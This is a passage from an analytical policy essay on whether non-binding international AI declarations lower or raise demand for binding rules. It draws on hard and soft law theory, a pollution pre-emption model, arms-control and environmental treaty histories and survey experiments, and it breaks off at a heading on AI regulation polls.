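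Shaffer and Pollack's expectations depend mainly on distributive conflict, or disagreement over how benefits and burdens are divided. They compare it to a couple who want to holiday together, but one prefers the mountains and the other the beach. Neither wants to go alone, so the difficulty is agreeing on a destination rather than preventing cheating. Governments are in a similar position when they all want a common standard but each wants the others to do the adapting.

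The number of forums also matters. If several organisations deal with the same subject and none ranks above the others, a government that loses in one can try again in another. Shaffer and Pollack combine the two conditions.

| | Little conflict over who gains | Strong conflict over who gains |
|---|---|---|
| One forum | Complements | Possibly antagonists, but fixed membership and voting rules limit the opportunities |
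| Several overlapping forums | Possibly complements, with some problems of coordination | Probably antagonists |

Their examples of complements include agreements on the ozone layer and on foreign bribery. Both began with non-binding texts, and treaties followed once EU members came to favour binding rules.

Shaffer and Pollack use trade in films and other cultural goods to show how a declaration can help produce one binding treaty while working against another. The EU wanted to protect its film industry from the free-trade rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). European governments first agreed a regional declaration on cultural diversity in 2000, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, adopted a worldwide one in 2001. A binding convention followed in 2005, with 148 countries in favour and only the United States and Israel against. The declarations helped produce this convention,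 but the EU's aim was to get WTO judges to apply the older, stricter trade rules more leniently. Shaffer and Pollack thought the judges might do so, but did not claim that they had.

Shaffer and Pollack mostly discuss soft texts that weaken existing rules, rather than ones that prevent new rules. They come closest to the critics' argument when they quote the legal scholar Laurence Helfer on intellectual property. Helfer suggested that governments can satisfy interest groups by acting in a weak forum while avoiding stronger rules elsewhere, and that this might draw attention and resources away from effective treaty-making. The critics make the same arguments about avoidance and diversion, but Helfer offered them as possibilities.

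It can also be hard to tell whether a non-binding agreement is an antagonist or a complement of binding law. In *The Interaction of Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Shaffer and Pollack accepted that there is no clear line between the two, after another scholar objected that new law often begins by contradicting the old. A declaration that proposes a different test for dangerous models than an existing law uses might improve that law or undermine it, depending on how governments later use the declaration.

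### The United States, China and the European Union

Shaffer and Pollack wrote about the United States and the EU, whose markets were large enough for each to resist the other's standards. China now has similar market power, so it is reasonable to extend their theory to China. But they set aside military rivalry, in which a state may refuse a deal that benefits it because its rival would benefit more. This concern probably matters a great deal between the United States and China, and it makes both binding and non-binding agreements harder to reach than the theory suggests.

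Some narrow dangers probably involve little distributive conflict. None of the three would gain if terrorists used an AI model to make a biological weapon, and a common list of warning signs would require little sacrifice from any of them. For dangers like this, the theory supports the defenders' view that a declaration can lead to binding rules.

Duties on frontier developers are more divisive. Most of the cost would fall on American and Chinese companies. The EU already has its AI Act, so a worldwide rule modelled on it would require less change in Europe than elsewhere. Governments can also choose among the UN, the summits, the OECD and the Council of Europe. Under these conditions, Shaffer and Pollack would expect antagonism between binding and non-binding rules. For example, a government might promote a light voluntary standard and then argue that meeting it is enough to comply with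 the AI Act.

Governments' actions so far only partly fit this theory. The American and Chinese General Assembly resolutions of 2024 look like competition, although the United States co-sponsored the Chinese one. The Council of Europe convention fits better. Shaffer and Pollack expect powerful states that disagree to settle for general wording that takes neither side, and the convention's flexible treatment of private companies is such a compromise. The Call for Control also fits, because less powerful states tend to rely on soft law when they can't win enough support for a treaty.

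### How a voluntary measure can stop a campaign

The clearest theory of displacement comes from the economics of pollution. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies can prevent a law by cutting pollution voluntarily.

1. Companies decide how much to cut before anyone has campaigned for a statute.
2. The public sees the cut and decides whether to campaign. Campaigning costs money and effort.
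3. If the statute would improve on the voluntary cut by less than the campaign would cost, the public doesn't campaign.
4. Companies foresee this. They cut just enough to stop the campaign, provided that this costs them less than the statute would.

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies avoid regulation by giving the public part of what it wants. The researchers also looked at data on toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups as an indicator of how likely regulation was. Companies released less where membership rose. This supports the idea that companies respond to the threat of regulation, but it doesn't show how many statutes they prevented.

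Suppose, using invented numbers, that a statute is worth 100 to the public, and that a campaign for it costs 30 and is sure to succeed. Campaigning would leave the public with 70. A voluntary measure that people believe is worth 70 is therefore just enough to stop them from campaigning, because the statute would add only 30, which is what the campaign would cost. The public loses if the measure is actually worth less than 70.

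Pre-emption is efficient if the measure really delivers 70, because the public loses nothing by not campaigning, the companies avoid a statute that would have cost them more, and nobody has to pay for a campaign. If the measure delivers only 20, the result is lulling. The public loses 50 compared with campaigning, entirely because the measure delivered less than people believed it would.

In both cases the companies acted to avoid a statute, and the same number of statutes passed. Critics who claim that the public was worse off therefore need to show that the voluntary measure delivered less than people expected, not only that it stopped a law or that a company or government wanted to escape a binding rule.

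Thomas Lyon, who developed the model with Maxwell and Hackett, was fairly relaxed about the danger of voluntary action displacing law in Regulation's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003). He argued that if voluntary action disappoints people, they can still campaign for a law with the resources they have saved in the meantime. That works best when people can check the results. Residents can compare a factory's emissions from year to year, but a weak AI safety test may look adequate until an AI model causes serious harm. The public could therefore go without the benefits of a stronger law for a long time before anyone noticed.

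### Does the model fit declarations?

The model applies only if the threat of regulation is believable. Suppose the campaign in the example has only a 50% chance of success, and the voluntary measure stays in place if the campaign fails. A measure worth 40 is now enough to stop the campaign, because a 50% chance of gaining another 60 is worth only 30. If the chance of success falls to 25%, the campaign is not worth its cost even without a voluntary measure, since a 25% chance of gaining 100 is worth 25. A declaration that a government signs in that case does not pre-empt regulation, because there would have been no campaign for it anyway.

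Industries and governments seem to turn to voluntary measures under different conditions. Lyon thought that industries tend to regulate themselves when they fear a law, and gave the example of the American chemical industry after the Bhopal disaster in India. The American government's voluntary programmes tended to appear when a law was already out of reach. The Clinton administration proposed energy taxes in early 1993, gave up by June in the face of strong opposition, and announced subsidies and voluntary programmes instead later that year. The programmes couldn't have caused the tax to fail, because they came afterwards. AI declarations may be similar where governments signed them after deciding that binding rules were unobtainable.

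A voluntary programme can undermine binding rules even before it exists. Lyon pointed out that companies have more reason to spend money on defeating a bill if they expect a generous programme to follow. Similarly, an AI developer could have more to gain from lobbying against a bill if it expects the bill's failure to lead to a friendly declaration, with good publicity for those who sign. To support this argument, a critic would need evidence of what companies expected while the bill was still under consideration.

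The companies in the model pay for real reductions in pollution, whereas a government that signs a declaration may promise very little and spend almost nothing. Such a declaration gives the public few of the benefits of a statute, so it can stop a campaign for one only if people overestimate what the declaration does. Bare declarations are therefore more likely to give people false reassurance than to pre-empt a law efficiently. A declaration that led companies to accept thorough outside testing would be closer to the model.

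The Paris Call includes companies, but only some of the leading developers signed it. That should make it less effective at pre-empting a law, since the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* found the strongest effects when every company in an industry joined.

Voluntary action by only some companies may even help to bring about stricter rules. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve production of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by 1999. After new evidence of damage in March 1988, the chemical company DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs altogether by 1999. In June 1990 governments tightened the treaty to require a full phase-out by 2000, and many observers gave part of the credit to DuPont's pledge, which had shown that replacing CFCs was affordable. DuPont was also ahead of its rivals in developing substitutes, so it gained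 when they had to switch.

An AI developer that tests its models well and cheaply could have a similar interest in compulsory testing, but nobody has shown that this is why some developers signed the Paris Call. Governments could also create such an interest deliberately. Lyon described an American plan to give companies credit for early cuts in greenhouse gases. The credits would have value only if a compulsory system followed, so companies that had earned them would want the law to pass. Legislators could offer similar credit to developers that accept outside testing now.

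### What theory can and cannot show

These theories are most useful for ruling out quick conclusions. A government may have sensible reasons for choosing a soft text, and a company that acts to avoid a law may still leave the public no worse off. But the theories do not refute the critics' argument, because under the pre-emption model well-informed and rational people could stop demanding a law simply because the campaign is no longer worth the effort.

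In the worked example, the size of the public's loss depends on how likely a statute was, how much people trusted the voluntary measure and how much it delivered. Theory alone can't determine these quantities, and nobody has good estimates of them for the AI declarations. The model also treats the public as one person, although a measure that satisfies most voters may do nothing for the people at greatest risk.

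The historical cases that accompany the theories don't show how often non-binding agreements displace binding ones. Shaffer and Pollack suspect that earlier scholars found so many non-binding texts leading to treaties because they mostly studied subjects on which the United States and the EU agreed. Their own cases are skewed in the other direction, since they chose several to illustrate conflict.

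## What earlier international agreements show

People made the same predictions about earlier agreements, on subjects from nuclear tests to pesticides, and enough time has passed to check some of them. Arms control is the best place to look for lulling, while environmental agreements are more useful for checking whether a non-binding text leads to a treaty.

### The 1963 test ban

In the summer of 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. Before the Senate hearings, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, reviewed the treaty's political and military effects. Their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, sent the secretary of state a list of questions, including how far the treaty would reduce world tension and restrain the arms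 race (Taylor, 1963, *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27*).

TIME's *Defense* reported, from censored testimony that the Senate released, that the Chiefs backed the treaty but had many doubts. Taylor expected the Soviet Union to cheat by testing in secret, but he worried more about the West's reaction. He told senators that the Chiefs' most serious reservations came from "the fear of a euphoria in the West which will eventually reduce our vigilance".

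Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, collected this warning and others like it in Arms Control Wonk's *Lulling and Stifling* (2014). The strategist Robert Strausz-Hupé testified at the hearings that one of the treaty's greatest dangers was the feeling that relations with Moscow were improving step by step. He later said that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, would finish off NATO. Krepon considered all these warnings false alarms.

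The Chiefs asked for four safeguards in return for their support: a vigorous programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better ways of detecting Soviet tests. The Senate insisted on them and approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The United States then carried out more than 700 underground tests, about two a month, before it stopped testing in 1992.

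It is hard to call that a loss of vigilance. But the Senate acted on Taylor's warning, so this isn't a clean test of his prediction. Without the safeguards, Congress might have let the laboratories decline. The episode does show that a government can sign an agreement and still guard against complacency, if someone has the power to insist on it.

The 1963 test ban treaty needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so its sceptics could demand concessions in exchange for their votes. An AI declaration needs no such vote, so nobody can demand, say, a domestic testing law in exchange for approval. The test ban's good record is therefore less reassuring about declarations than it first appears.

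The partial test ban treaty may also have lowered demand for a full ban. Governments had spent years trying to ban all nuclear tests, and the partial ban was what they managed to agree on. According to the National Security Archive (2003), a research group that publishes declassified documents, it eased worldwide anxiety about radioactive fallout. Governments did not complete a comprehensive ban until 1996, and that treaty is still not in force. A critic of AI declarations could argue that the partial ban delayed the full one by a generation.

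That reading has two problems. Efforts to reach a comprehensive ban were already struggling before the partial ban existed, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. And moving the superpowers' tests underground greatly reduced fallout, so people worried mainly about fallout got most of what they wanted. In the pollution model's terms, this looks more like efficient pre-emption than lulling. People who wanted to end the arms race itself had more reason to feel cheated.

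### Defence spending after agreements

The fear of euphoria returned in 1972 with the SALT I accords, which limited American and Soviet missiles. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, responded to it at a White House briefing for members of Congress. The deepest question, he said, was "not whether we can trust the Soviets, but whether we can trust ourselves". Arms Control Wonk records his view that the country should not have to keep up avoidable tension to pay for weapons it needed for its survival anyway. This is a good reply to the idea that governments should avoid agreements because voters might relax, but it isn't evidence of whether voters do relax.

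Carnesale and Haass (1987) used detailed case studies of past agreements to test common claims about arms control in *Superpower Arms Control*, a book commissioned by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The cases did not support the claim that agreements lull the United States into spending less on defence. The journal *Foreign Affairs* summed up the evidence as "quite the contrary", which suggests that agreements tended to go with more spending.

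The agency may have favoured this answer because it negotiated arms control, although in the 1980s it served Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the SALT II treaty. A bigger problem is that many other things affect defence budgets. The test ban came shortly before the American build-up in Vietnam, and SALT I came as American troops were leaving. Case studies can take such events into account, but they can't show what Congress would have spent in the same years without an agreement. They are good evidence against a large and regular lulling effect, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

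Even committed opponents of arms control accept the finding about military spending. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, has criticised arms control for years. Its vice president, Trachtenberg, wrote in *Overselling and Underperforming* (2021) that the agreements "did not lead to reduced military expenditures". He quoted the Harvard professor Paul Doty, who observed in 1975 that hopes for smaller military budgets had receded since SALT I. By then, both superpowers were fitting several warheads to each missile.

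Trachtenberg's explanation is similar to the story of the safeguards. The Nixon and Carter administrations presented the SALT agreements as good for American security only if Congress also paid for new weapons. In 2010 the Senate approved New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, after the Obama administration promised to modernise the nuclear forces. Presidents thus repeatedly used military spending to win support for agreements. William Van Cleave, who had been on the SALT negotiating team, thought it inconsistent to say that a treaty made the country safer but needed so many new weapons to go with it.

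The institute now criticises what the money bought. Trachtenberg argued that the United States often failed to carry out the modernisation it had promised, and that it cut its nuclear stockpile by more than 75% after the Cold War while Russia kept developing new systems. Dodge (2026) goes further in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, blaming a century of disappointing agreements on five mistaken beliefs, including that negotiating improves relations between rivals and that other countries will follow American restraint. She says the United States delayed, shrank or cancelled its nuclear programmes after the Cold War, and no adversary did the same.

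Dodge's evidence about the Soviet Union and Russia is stronger than her evidence that agreements caused American restraint. According to Trachtenberg, Soviet strategic warheads rose from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s, so SALT I plainly did not lead Moscow to ease its build-up. But Dodge says American nuclear testing ended after President Clinton signed the comprehensive test ban, which he did in 1996, four years after the last American test. She also attributes the West's large military cuts to a belief that trade and globalisation would make Russia and China more liberal. If that belief drove the cuts, governments might have made many of them without any treaty.

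Dodge is more persuasive about politicians. She argues that leaders who celebrate an agreement become invested in it, and that no government likes to tell voters they are less safe than before. Governments therefore play down violations and treat people who point them out as alarmists. This kind of lulling would not appear in a budget. It could easily happen with a declaration, because no inspector or court will announce a breach if the signatories keep quiet.

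She recommends attaching a red team of official sceptics to every negotiation, and having Congress ask in advance which violations are likely and what the government would do about them. Ministers could answer the same questions before endorsing an AI text. Doing so would have very little downside for them beyond losing some of the good publicity.

### The Forest Principles and the talks that followed

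In June 1992, governments met in Rio de Janeiro for the Earth Summit, a UN conference on the environment and development. They adopted a non-binding text on forests and called for a treaty on trade in dangerous chemicals. More than 30 years later, there is a chemicals treaty but no global treaty on forests. The same governments made both decisions at the same meeting, so the general political mood of 1992 can't explain the difference.

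The leaders of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, had called for a forest agreement in 1990. Many developing countries, with Malaysia and India among the most outspoken, saw it as an attempt by rich countries to control how they used their own land. Negotiators at Rio settled for the Forest Principles, whose full title begins "Non-legally binding authoritative statement of principles".

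Governments had already sought a treaty and failed to agree on one, so the declaration did not displace a treaty at Rio. Events after Rio are more useful to critics. The UN set up a temporary panel on forests in 1995, replaced it with a temporary forum in 1997, and created a permanent UN Forum on Forests in 2000. In the meantime, Malaysia came to accept the idea of a treaty and the United States turned against it. *The Development of Global Forest Policy*, from the London research institute IIED, traces how tensions between richer and poorer countries changed.

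The temporary bodies spent five years producing proposals for better forest management. By 2004 most countries had not yet decided whether to carry them out, according to Down To Earth's *United Nations Forum on Forests fails to propose reforms*. The European Union had predicted that the forum's session in May 2005 would be a turning point. Delegates provisionally agreed four global goals, including an end to the loss of forest cover. Thirteen years after adopting a voluntary text at Rio, they also agreed in principle to negotiate the terms of reference for another one later, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–13 May 2022* (2022).

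In *Hostage to Norms*, the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov (2005) examines why governments did not abandon their deadlocked talks. He describes the forum as a hollow body that they deliberately deprived of decision-making powers. Part of his explanation is that governments have come to expect one another to deal with environmental problems together. Walking out would break that expectation, but they can meet it by joining a body with no powers, which obliges them to do almost nothing.

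In later work Dimitrov called such bodies "empty institutions" and argued that governments design them not to deliver. On this account, they hide failed negotiations behind an appearance of progress and take the place of institutions that might have worked. In the academic literature, this comes closest to the critics' full argument about AI declarations, because it claims both that governments mislead the public and that they avoid a stronger policy.

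His best evidence is the forum's mandate. The forum can't take decisions, so it can't produce a forest policy, and its founders knew this when they wrote the rules. The mandate is weaker evidence of their motives, because it also required the forum to consider, within five years, how governments might develop a legal framework for forests. Countries that opposed a treaty accepted the forum because it was weak, but countries that wanted one could have accepted it as the only way to keep the subject under discussion.

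It is harder to say whether the forum made a treaty less likely. Governments could cite it as evidence that they were acting, and diplomats spent many years on it. Willing countries could have written their own treaty in that time, but there is no good evidence that they would have. IUFRO, the forest researchers' union, credits the organisations involved with raising awareness but reports an "undeniable sense that the regime as a whole is failing".

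Some narrower rules on forests were binding. Producers and consumers of tropical timber had a binding trade agreement throughout these years. In 2023 the EU adopted a law against selling products linked to deforestation, although it has since delayed applying it. Decades of voluntary talks did not prevent that law, which needed no agreement from Brazil or the United States.

### From voluntary consent to the Rotterdam Convention

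In the 1970s and 1980s, companies often exported pesticides that their own governments had banned. Many buyers were in countries without the staff or laboratories to judge the risks. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) responded in 1985 with a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) followed in 1987 with voluntary guidelines on exchanging information about chemicals.

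In 1989 the two organisations added a procedure called prior informed consent, under which a country decides in advance whether it will accept imports of a listed chemical. They began running it jointly in 1992. A group of experts met eight times and chose 27 products for the list, as FAO explains in its guide to the convention. In the form that the treaty later gave it, the procedure works like this:

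1. The secretariat sends every country a document on the chemical, with its hazards, the reasons other governments restricted it and possible alternatives.
2. Each country answers whether it will allow imports, refuse them or allow them on conditions.
3. The secretariat circulates the answers every six months, together with the names of countries that have not replied.
4. Exporting countries must make sure that their companies respect the answers.

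International regulation of the pesticide trade was already working before anyone had drafted a treaty. In *Global norms and the international regulation of pesticide production and use*, Hough (1994) divided pesticide politics into seven issues and found that governments had developed effective common decision-making on only two, one of which was trade. The other five, including environmental pollution, were essentially unregulated.

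At Rio, governments called for a binding version of the procedure by 2000. The governing bodies of FAO and UNEP authorised negotiations in 1994 and 1995, and the talks ran from March 1996 to March 1998, ending two years ahead of the deadline. When the US, Canada and the European Community put forward proposals in May 1997, delegates still disagreed fundamentally about the treaty's scope, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26–30 May 1997* (1997) shows. But they had already agreed to write a treaty.

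The convention opened for signature in Rotterdam on 10 September 1998 and included all 27 products from the voluntary list. Governments ran the new procedure voluntarily until the treaty entered into force in February 2004, and more than 170 countries named offices to handle the work, according to the Rotterdam Convention secretariat's history.

Chemical companies opposed the consent rule at first. Hough writes that their support in the early 1990s, after a campaign led by the Pesticide Action Network, secured the move to a binding rule. The 1984 leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, had strengthened the campaigners' position. Companies also had commercial reasons to accept the treaty. The European Community had made the procedure compulsory for its own exporters in 1992, so a treaty would put their competitors under the same duty. The treaty also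 bans no chemicals, so a company can keep selling a listed chemical to any country that agrees to take it.

In *Poisons in the System*, Hough (2003) argues that international pesticide rules were possible only because they served human health and world trade as well as nature. Pressure groups and scientists put pesticides on the agenda, but he thinks governments give more weight to health and trade than to nature for its own sake.

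There is a strong case that the voluntary procedure helped shape the treaty's content, since the negotiators took over an existing list, method and network of national offices. It's less certain that these made the treaty come sooner. Without a voluntary procedure, demand for a treaty might have grown faster after Bhopal. But the 1985 code did not yet require consent, which suggests that a binding consent rule was still some way off at the time.

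The treaty's history also makes it possible to separate the effect of legal obligation from the effect of precise rules. Krueger (2000), in *Information in International Environmental Governance*, used measures such as countries' response rates to judge how well the procedure worked. He found that the treaty's version of the procedure had made the exchange of information clearer and more transparent, but he published this more than three years before the treaty bound any country. The improvement must therefore have come largely from better rules, and perhaps from the expectation that they would soon be law.

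Once the treaty was in force, its binding form made the list of chemicals hard to expand. Additions require consensus, so a few countries can block them. PAN UK complains in *The Rotterdam Convention* (2023) that such blocking deprives poorer countries of information they need about hazardous products. PAN UK campaigns against pesticides, but its complaint fits Guzman and Meyer's point that treaties are hard to update.

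### What might explain the difference

Several features separate the two cases, and the AI texts share some with each.

| | Forests | Hazardous chemicals | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to a treaty | Strong before Rio and afterwards, though from different countries | Early resistance from industry, but a mandate from governments in 1992 | The United States rejects global governance; China's position is less clear |
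| Precision of the voluntary text | General principles | A list of products and a fixed procedure | Names some dangerous capabilities but sets no thresholds |
| Monitoring | A forum with no power to decide | A secretariat that publishes each country's answers | No common body checks the summit promises |
| Industry | No united demand for a treaty | Came to support binding rules | Divided |
| Main burden of a treaty | Limits on how countries use their own land | Sharing information and respecting import decisions | Anything from reporting incidents to halting a training run |

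On opposition and monitoring, AI looks more like the forest case. The UN's scientific panel studies the technology, and nobody has asked it to publish a list of governments that have broken their promises. On precision, AI is in between. The Seoul ministers' list of dangerous capabilities is more useful than a general principle, but an official could not apply it the way a customs officer can apply a list of 27 products.

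The AI industry's position is less clear, because only some of the leading developers signed the Paris Call. The chemical industry objected at first but changed its position after the Bhopal disaster, a long campaign and a European law. AI developers have now faced comparable pressure from the hacking incidents of 2026 and the EU's AI Act, though there has been no AI disaster on the scale of Bhopal.

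The last row of the table probably matters most. The forest talks concerned how a country may use a large part of its territory, while the chemicals treaty mostly governs the exchange of information. This fits Shaffer and Pollack's view that soft law leads to hard law more easily when there is little conflict over who bears the burden. A treaty that could stop a company from training a model would be closer to the forest case, while one on reporting serious AI incidents would be closer to the chemicals case. Governments could start an incident-reporting treaty the way the chemicals treaty started, with a standard form, a responsible office in each country and a published record of who has replied.

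These two cases do not test the explanation, because nearly all of the five features point in the same direction. The two histories would look the same if only monitoring mattered, or only industry support, or only low cost. The features also affect one another. Governments may have accepted a precise text with a secretariat because they were already willing to be bound, in which case precision was a sign of the coming treaty rather than a cause of it.

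The choice of cases is also a problem, as it was for Shaffer and Pollack. These two cases were chosen because they ended so differently, so they can't show how often a non-binding text becomes a treaty. The result also depends on when the comparison is made. In 2012, the non-binding Copenhagen climate accord of 2009 would have looked like the forest case, with no treaty to follow it, but governments adopted the Paris Agreement, a treaty, in 2015.

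The Bletchley Declaration is now three years old. Three years after the voluntary consent procedure for chemicals began, governments had a mandate to negotiate a treaty by a deadline, while the Forest Principles had led to another round of talks after the same period. Even in the chemicals case, which succeeded, the treaty came into force 15 years after the voluntary procedure began. An AI treaty that took as long after Bletchley would come into force in late 2038.

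## Experiments on whether voluntary measures lower demand for rules

Unlike historical cases, survey experiments can separate the effect of a voluntary measure from everything else happening at the time, though only on a small scale. Researchers randomly choose who reads about a measure, ask everyone whether they want a law, and compare the answers. If the groups are large, a difference between them is probably due to what people read. Most of these experiments concern the environment rather than AI, so they apply to AI declarations only by analogy.

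### Voluntary steps by companies

The most extensive experiments are in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by three Stanford researchers. They asked Americans about six possible rules. Five were bans on selling bluefin tuna, on genetically modified food, on plastic food containers, on insecticides that may kill bees, and on wind turbines where birds are at risk. The sixth would have required new cars to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020.

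Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, give the exact questions. The one about tuna went like this:

1. Each person read a short case for and against a ban and gave an opinion.
2. The researchers then asked the person to suppose that tuna companies had voluntarily agreed not to fish in some of the waters where bluefin live. They varied at random whether all the companies or only half had agreed, and whether the agreement covered 40% or 20% of the waters.
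3. The person gave an opinion on the ban again.
4. The researchers switched from all the companies to half, or the other way round, and asked once more.

The researchers put these questions to people who might demand or write environmental rules. They surveyed two groups of activists, 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed an online climate petition. For voters, they surveyed 1,708 adults who roughly matched the American population. They also surveyed 923 government officials in 2015 and another 608 in 2016.

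The table shows how far average support for a rule fell, on a scale from 0 to 100. It covers only the first voluntary measure each person read about on each subject.

| | All companies, larger step | All companies, smaller step | Half the companies, larger step | Half the companies, smaller step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon supporters | −20 | −15 | −6 | −4 |
| Petition signers | −20 | −12 | −3 | −1 |
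| Officials, 2015 | −12 | −8 | −2 | −1 |

Support among ordinary voters also fell substantially, and fell further when every company took part. Unlike the activists, voters reacted about equally to the larger and smaller steps.

This result is worrying because the pre-emption model is reassuring only if the public can judge what a voluntary measure is worth. Voters gave companies the same credit for protecting 20% of the waters as for 40%, so they don't seem able to judge this, and companies could choose the smaller promise. Voters may have responded this way because each saw only one of the two figures and had no way of telling whether it was high. Both figures were high, since only 2–3% of the world's oceans were closed to tuna fishing at the time. People who read about an AI declaration are in a worse position, because most of these texts contain no figure.

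In 2016 the researchers looked more closely at how the effect varied with the share of companies that joined. Support among officials fell by 14 points when all companies joined, but by only 8 points when 95% did and 4 points when 75% did. So the last 5% of companies accounted for over 40% of the effect. Presumably officials see a law as the way to deal with companies that stay out. If people think about governments in the same way, the Bletchley Declaration should have lowered demand for binding rules more than the two texts of autumn 2026, which the United States and China did not sign.

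People might have changed their answers because the researchers had asked the same question twice. Malhotra and colleagues checked this in 2018 with about 4,000 more people, some of whom gave an opinion only after reading about the voluntary measure. The results were much the same.

Other limits matter more. A fall in support is partly reasonable, since the companies in the scenarios had already dealt with some of the problem and each proposed law went further than they had. The scenarios also presented the companies' action as fact, with no campaigner or journalist to dispute it, and people answered within minutes. The officials were mostly local, such as council members and mayors, and more than nine in ten of those invited did not complete the survey.

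### Why other experiments found something different

Voluntary action can also raise support for a law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, ran two studies of what happens after companies adopt a contested practice, such as selling only cage-free eggs, and someone proposes to make it compulsory. They predicted that people might either think companies were handling the problem and see no need for a law, or learn from the companies' action that there was a problem that needed one. The results gave some support to the second prediction, although the effect depended on people's politics. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could mention companies' support when they explain a bill to the public.

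The most likely reason the results differ is that the teams asked about different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what some companies were already doing, so the companies' action may have made the law look practical. Malhotra and colleagues asked about much stricter laws, such as a ban on selling bluefin tuna, which goes well beyond an agreement to leave 40% of the waters alone.

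If this explanation is right, a voluntary step raises support for a law that copies it and lowers support for a law that goes further. An AI declaration on outside testing might then help a bill that requires such testing but hurt a bill that would stop companies from training the most dangerous models. This is inferred from comparing two sets of studies, which also differed in topics and participants. But it would explain how critics and defenders of the declarations could draw opposite conclusions from the same text, since many critics want stricter rules than any declaration describes.

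A Swiss experiment tested what happens when someone disputes the companies' claims. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 adults of voting age in late 2019. Some answered questions about disposable plastic in shops, and others about emissions from imported cars. Within each subject, people read one of these texts:

- A neutral description of a procedure in the Swiss parliament.
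- The companies' claims. The retailers, for instance, called themselves environmental pioneers and promised to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes, almost 5% of the plastic waste from Swiss households.
- The same claims, followed by what looked like a magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing, or pretending to be greener than they are.

People who read the accusation rated the companies' voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than people who read the neutral text. But the accusation had no clear effect on support for a law to cut plastic or emissions. Support for making car importers report on their progress rose by about a quarter of a point, but this rise was only borderline compared with the neutral text.

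This bears on Lyon's argument that disappointed people can always go back to campaigning. In Switzerland, learning that a measure was weak did little to increase demand for a law. But the companies' claims had not clearly lowered demand, so there was little to restore. The largest fall that Kolcava found after people read the claims alone was less than 4 points when converted to the 0–100 scale in the table above. The data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 8 points.

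People on the political left were an exception. The claims lowered their support for regulation, and adding the accusation did not raise it above the level in the neutral group. Among people on the right, the accusation raised support for some of the rules. Most demand for environmental rules comes from the left, so an average across all voters could hide a drop in support among the people most likely to campaign for them.

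The companies' claims may have had so little effect in Switzerland because participants read promises they had probably heard before from well-known companies and may already have discounted. The American researchers instead asked people to suppose that companies had agreed to act. Like the Swiss participants, the public usually hears about AI declarations as promises, in news stories that often quote a critic. That is a reason to expect a real declaration to have a smaller effect than the American experiments suggest.

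### Promises made by governments

Some experiments study the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which resembles the AI declarations more closely because governments made the promises. Paris is formally a treaty, but each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and faces no specified penalty for missing it.

Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, surveyed 2,230 American adults in late 2018, after President Trump had announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Some read about a future in which the country joined in 2021 and pledged to cut emissions by 25% within ten years. Others read that it refused to join and made no pledge. Everyone then chose between passing no new law and passing one that would cut emissions by 25%, at a cost of $32 a month to each household. The law was chosen by 78% of those who read about the pledge,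 compared with 64% of those who read that there was none. The pledge raised support among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

This is the best experimental evidence for the claim that declarations help lead to binding rules. All participants read that Paris had no legal or economic penalties, so those who wanted a law after the pledge did not think a court could enforce the pledge. They may have thought it wrong to break a promise or feared for their country's reputation, but the experiment did not separate these reasons.

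The experiment also differs from the AI case in ways that probably made the effect larger. The alternative to a pledge was a public refusal to join, which may itself have lowered support for a law. The alternative to the Bletchley Declaration was probably no declaration, so there would have been nothing to refuse. The Paris pledge also included a numerical target, which allowed Tingley and Tomz to tell people that passing no law would violate it. It is hard to name a law, or the lack of one, that would clearly violate the Bletchley Declaration.

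The researchers also offered a cheaper law, which would cut emissions by 10% for $10 a month. Across their experiments, they found that people judge laws by comparing them with a pledge. People became less willing to support a useful law if it fell short of an overly ambitious pledge, while an overly modest pledge made a modest law look good enough and reduced support for a stronger law.

Critics can use the result for modest pledges to argue that AI declarations weaken support for binding rules even when they don't falsely reassure voters. A voter could know that a declaration is voluntary and still worry about AI, yet come to see its contents as a reasonable amount for governments to do. Later bills that went further would then look extreme. This seems at least as plausible as voters thinking the problem has been solved, because many of the AI declarations require very little.

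*The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, by Tingley and Tomz, found that criticism from foreign countries made Americans more supportive of meeting their country's Paris commitments. The effect was larger when the United States had partly complied than when it had done nothing. The Swiss accusations of greenwashing had much less effect, perhaps because they concerned vague claims rather than a missed target. Criticism of a government that ignores an AI declaration would probably have the same weakness.

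### What polls on AI regulation measure

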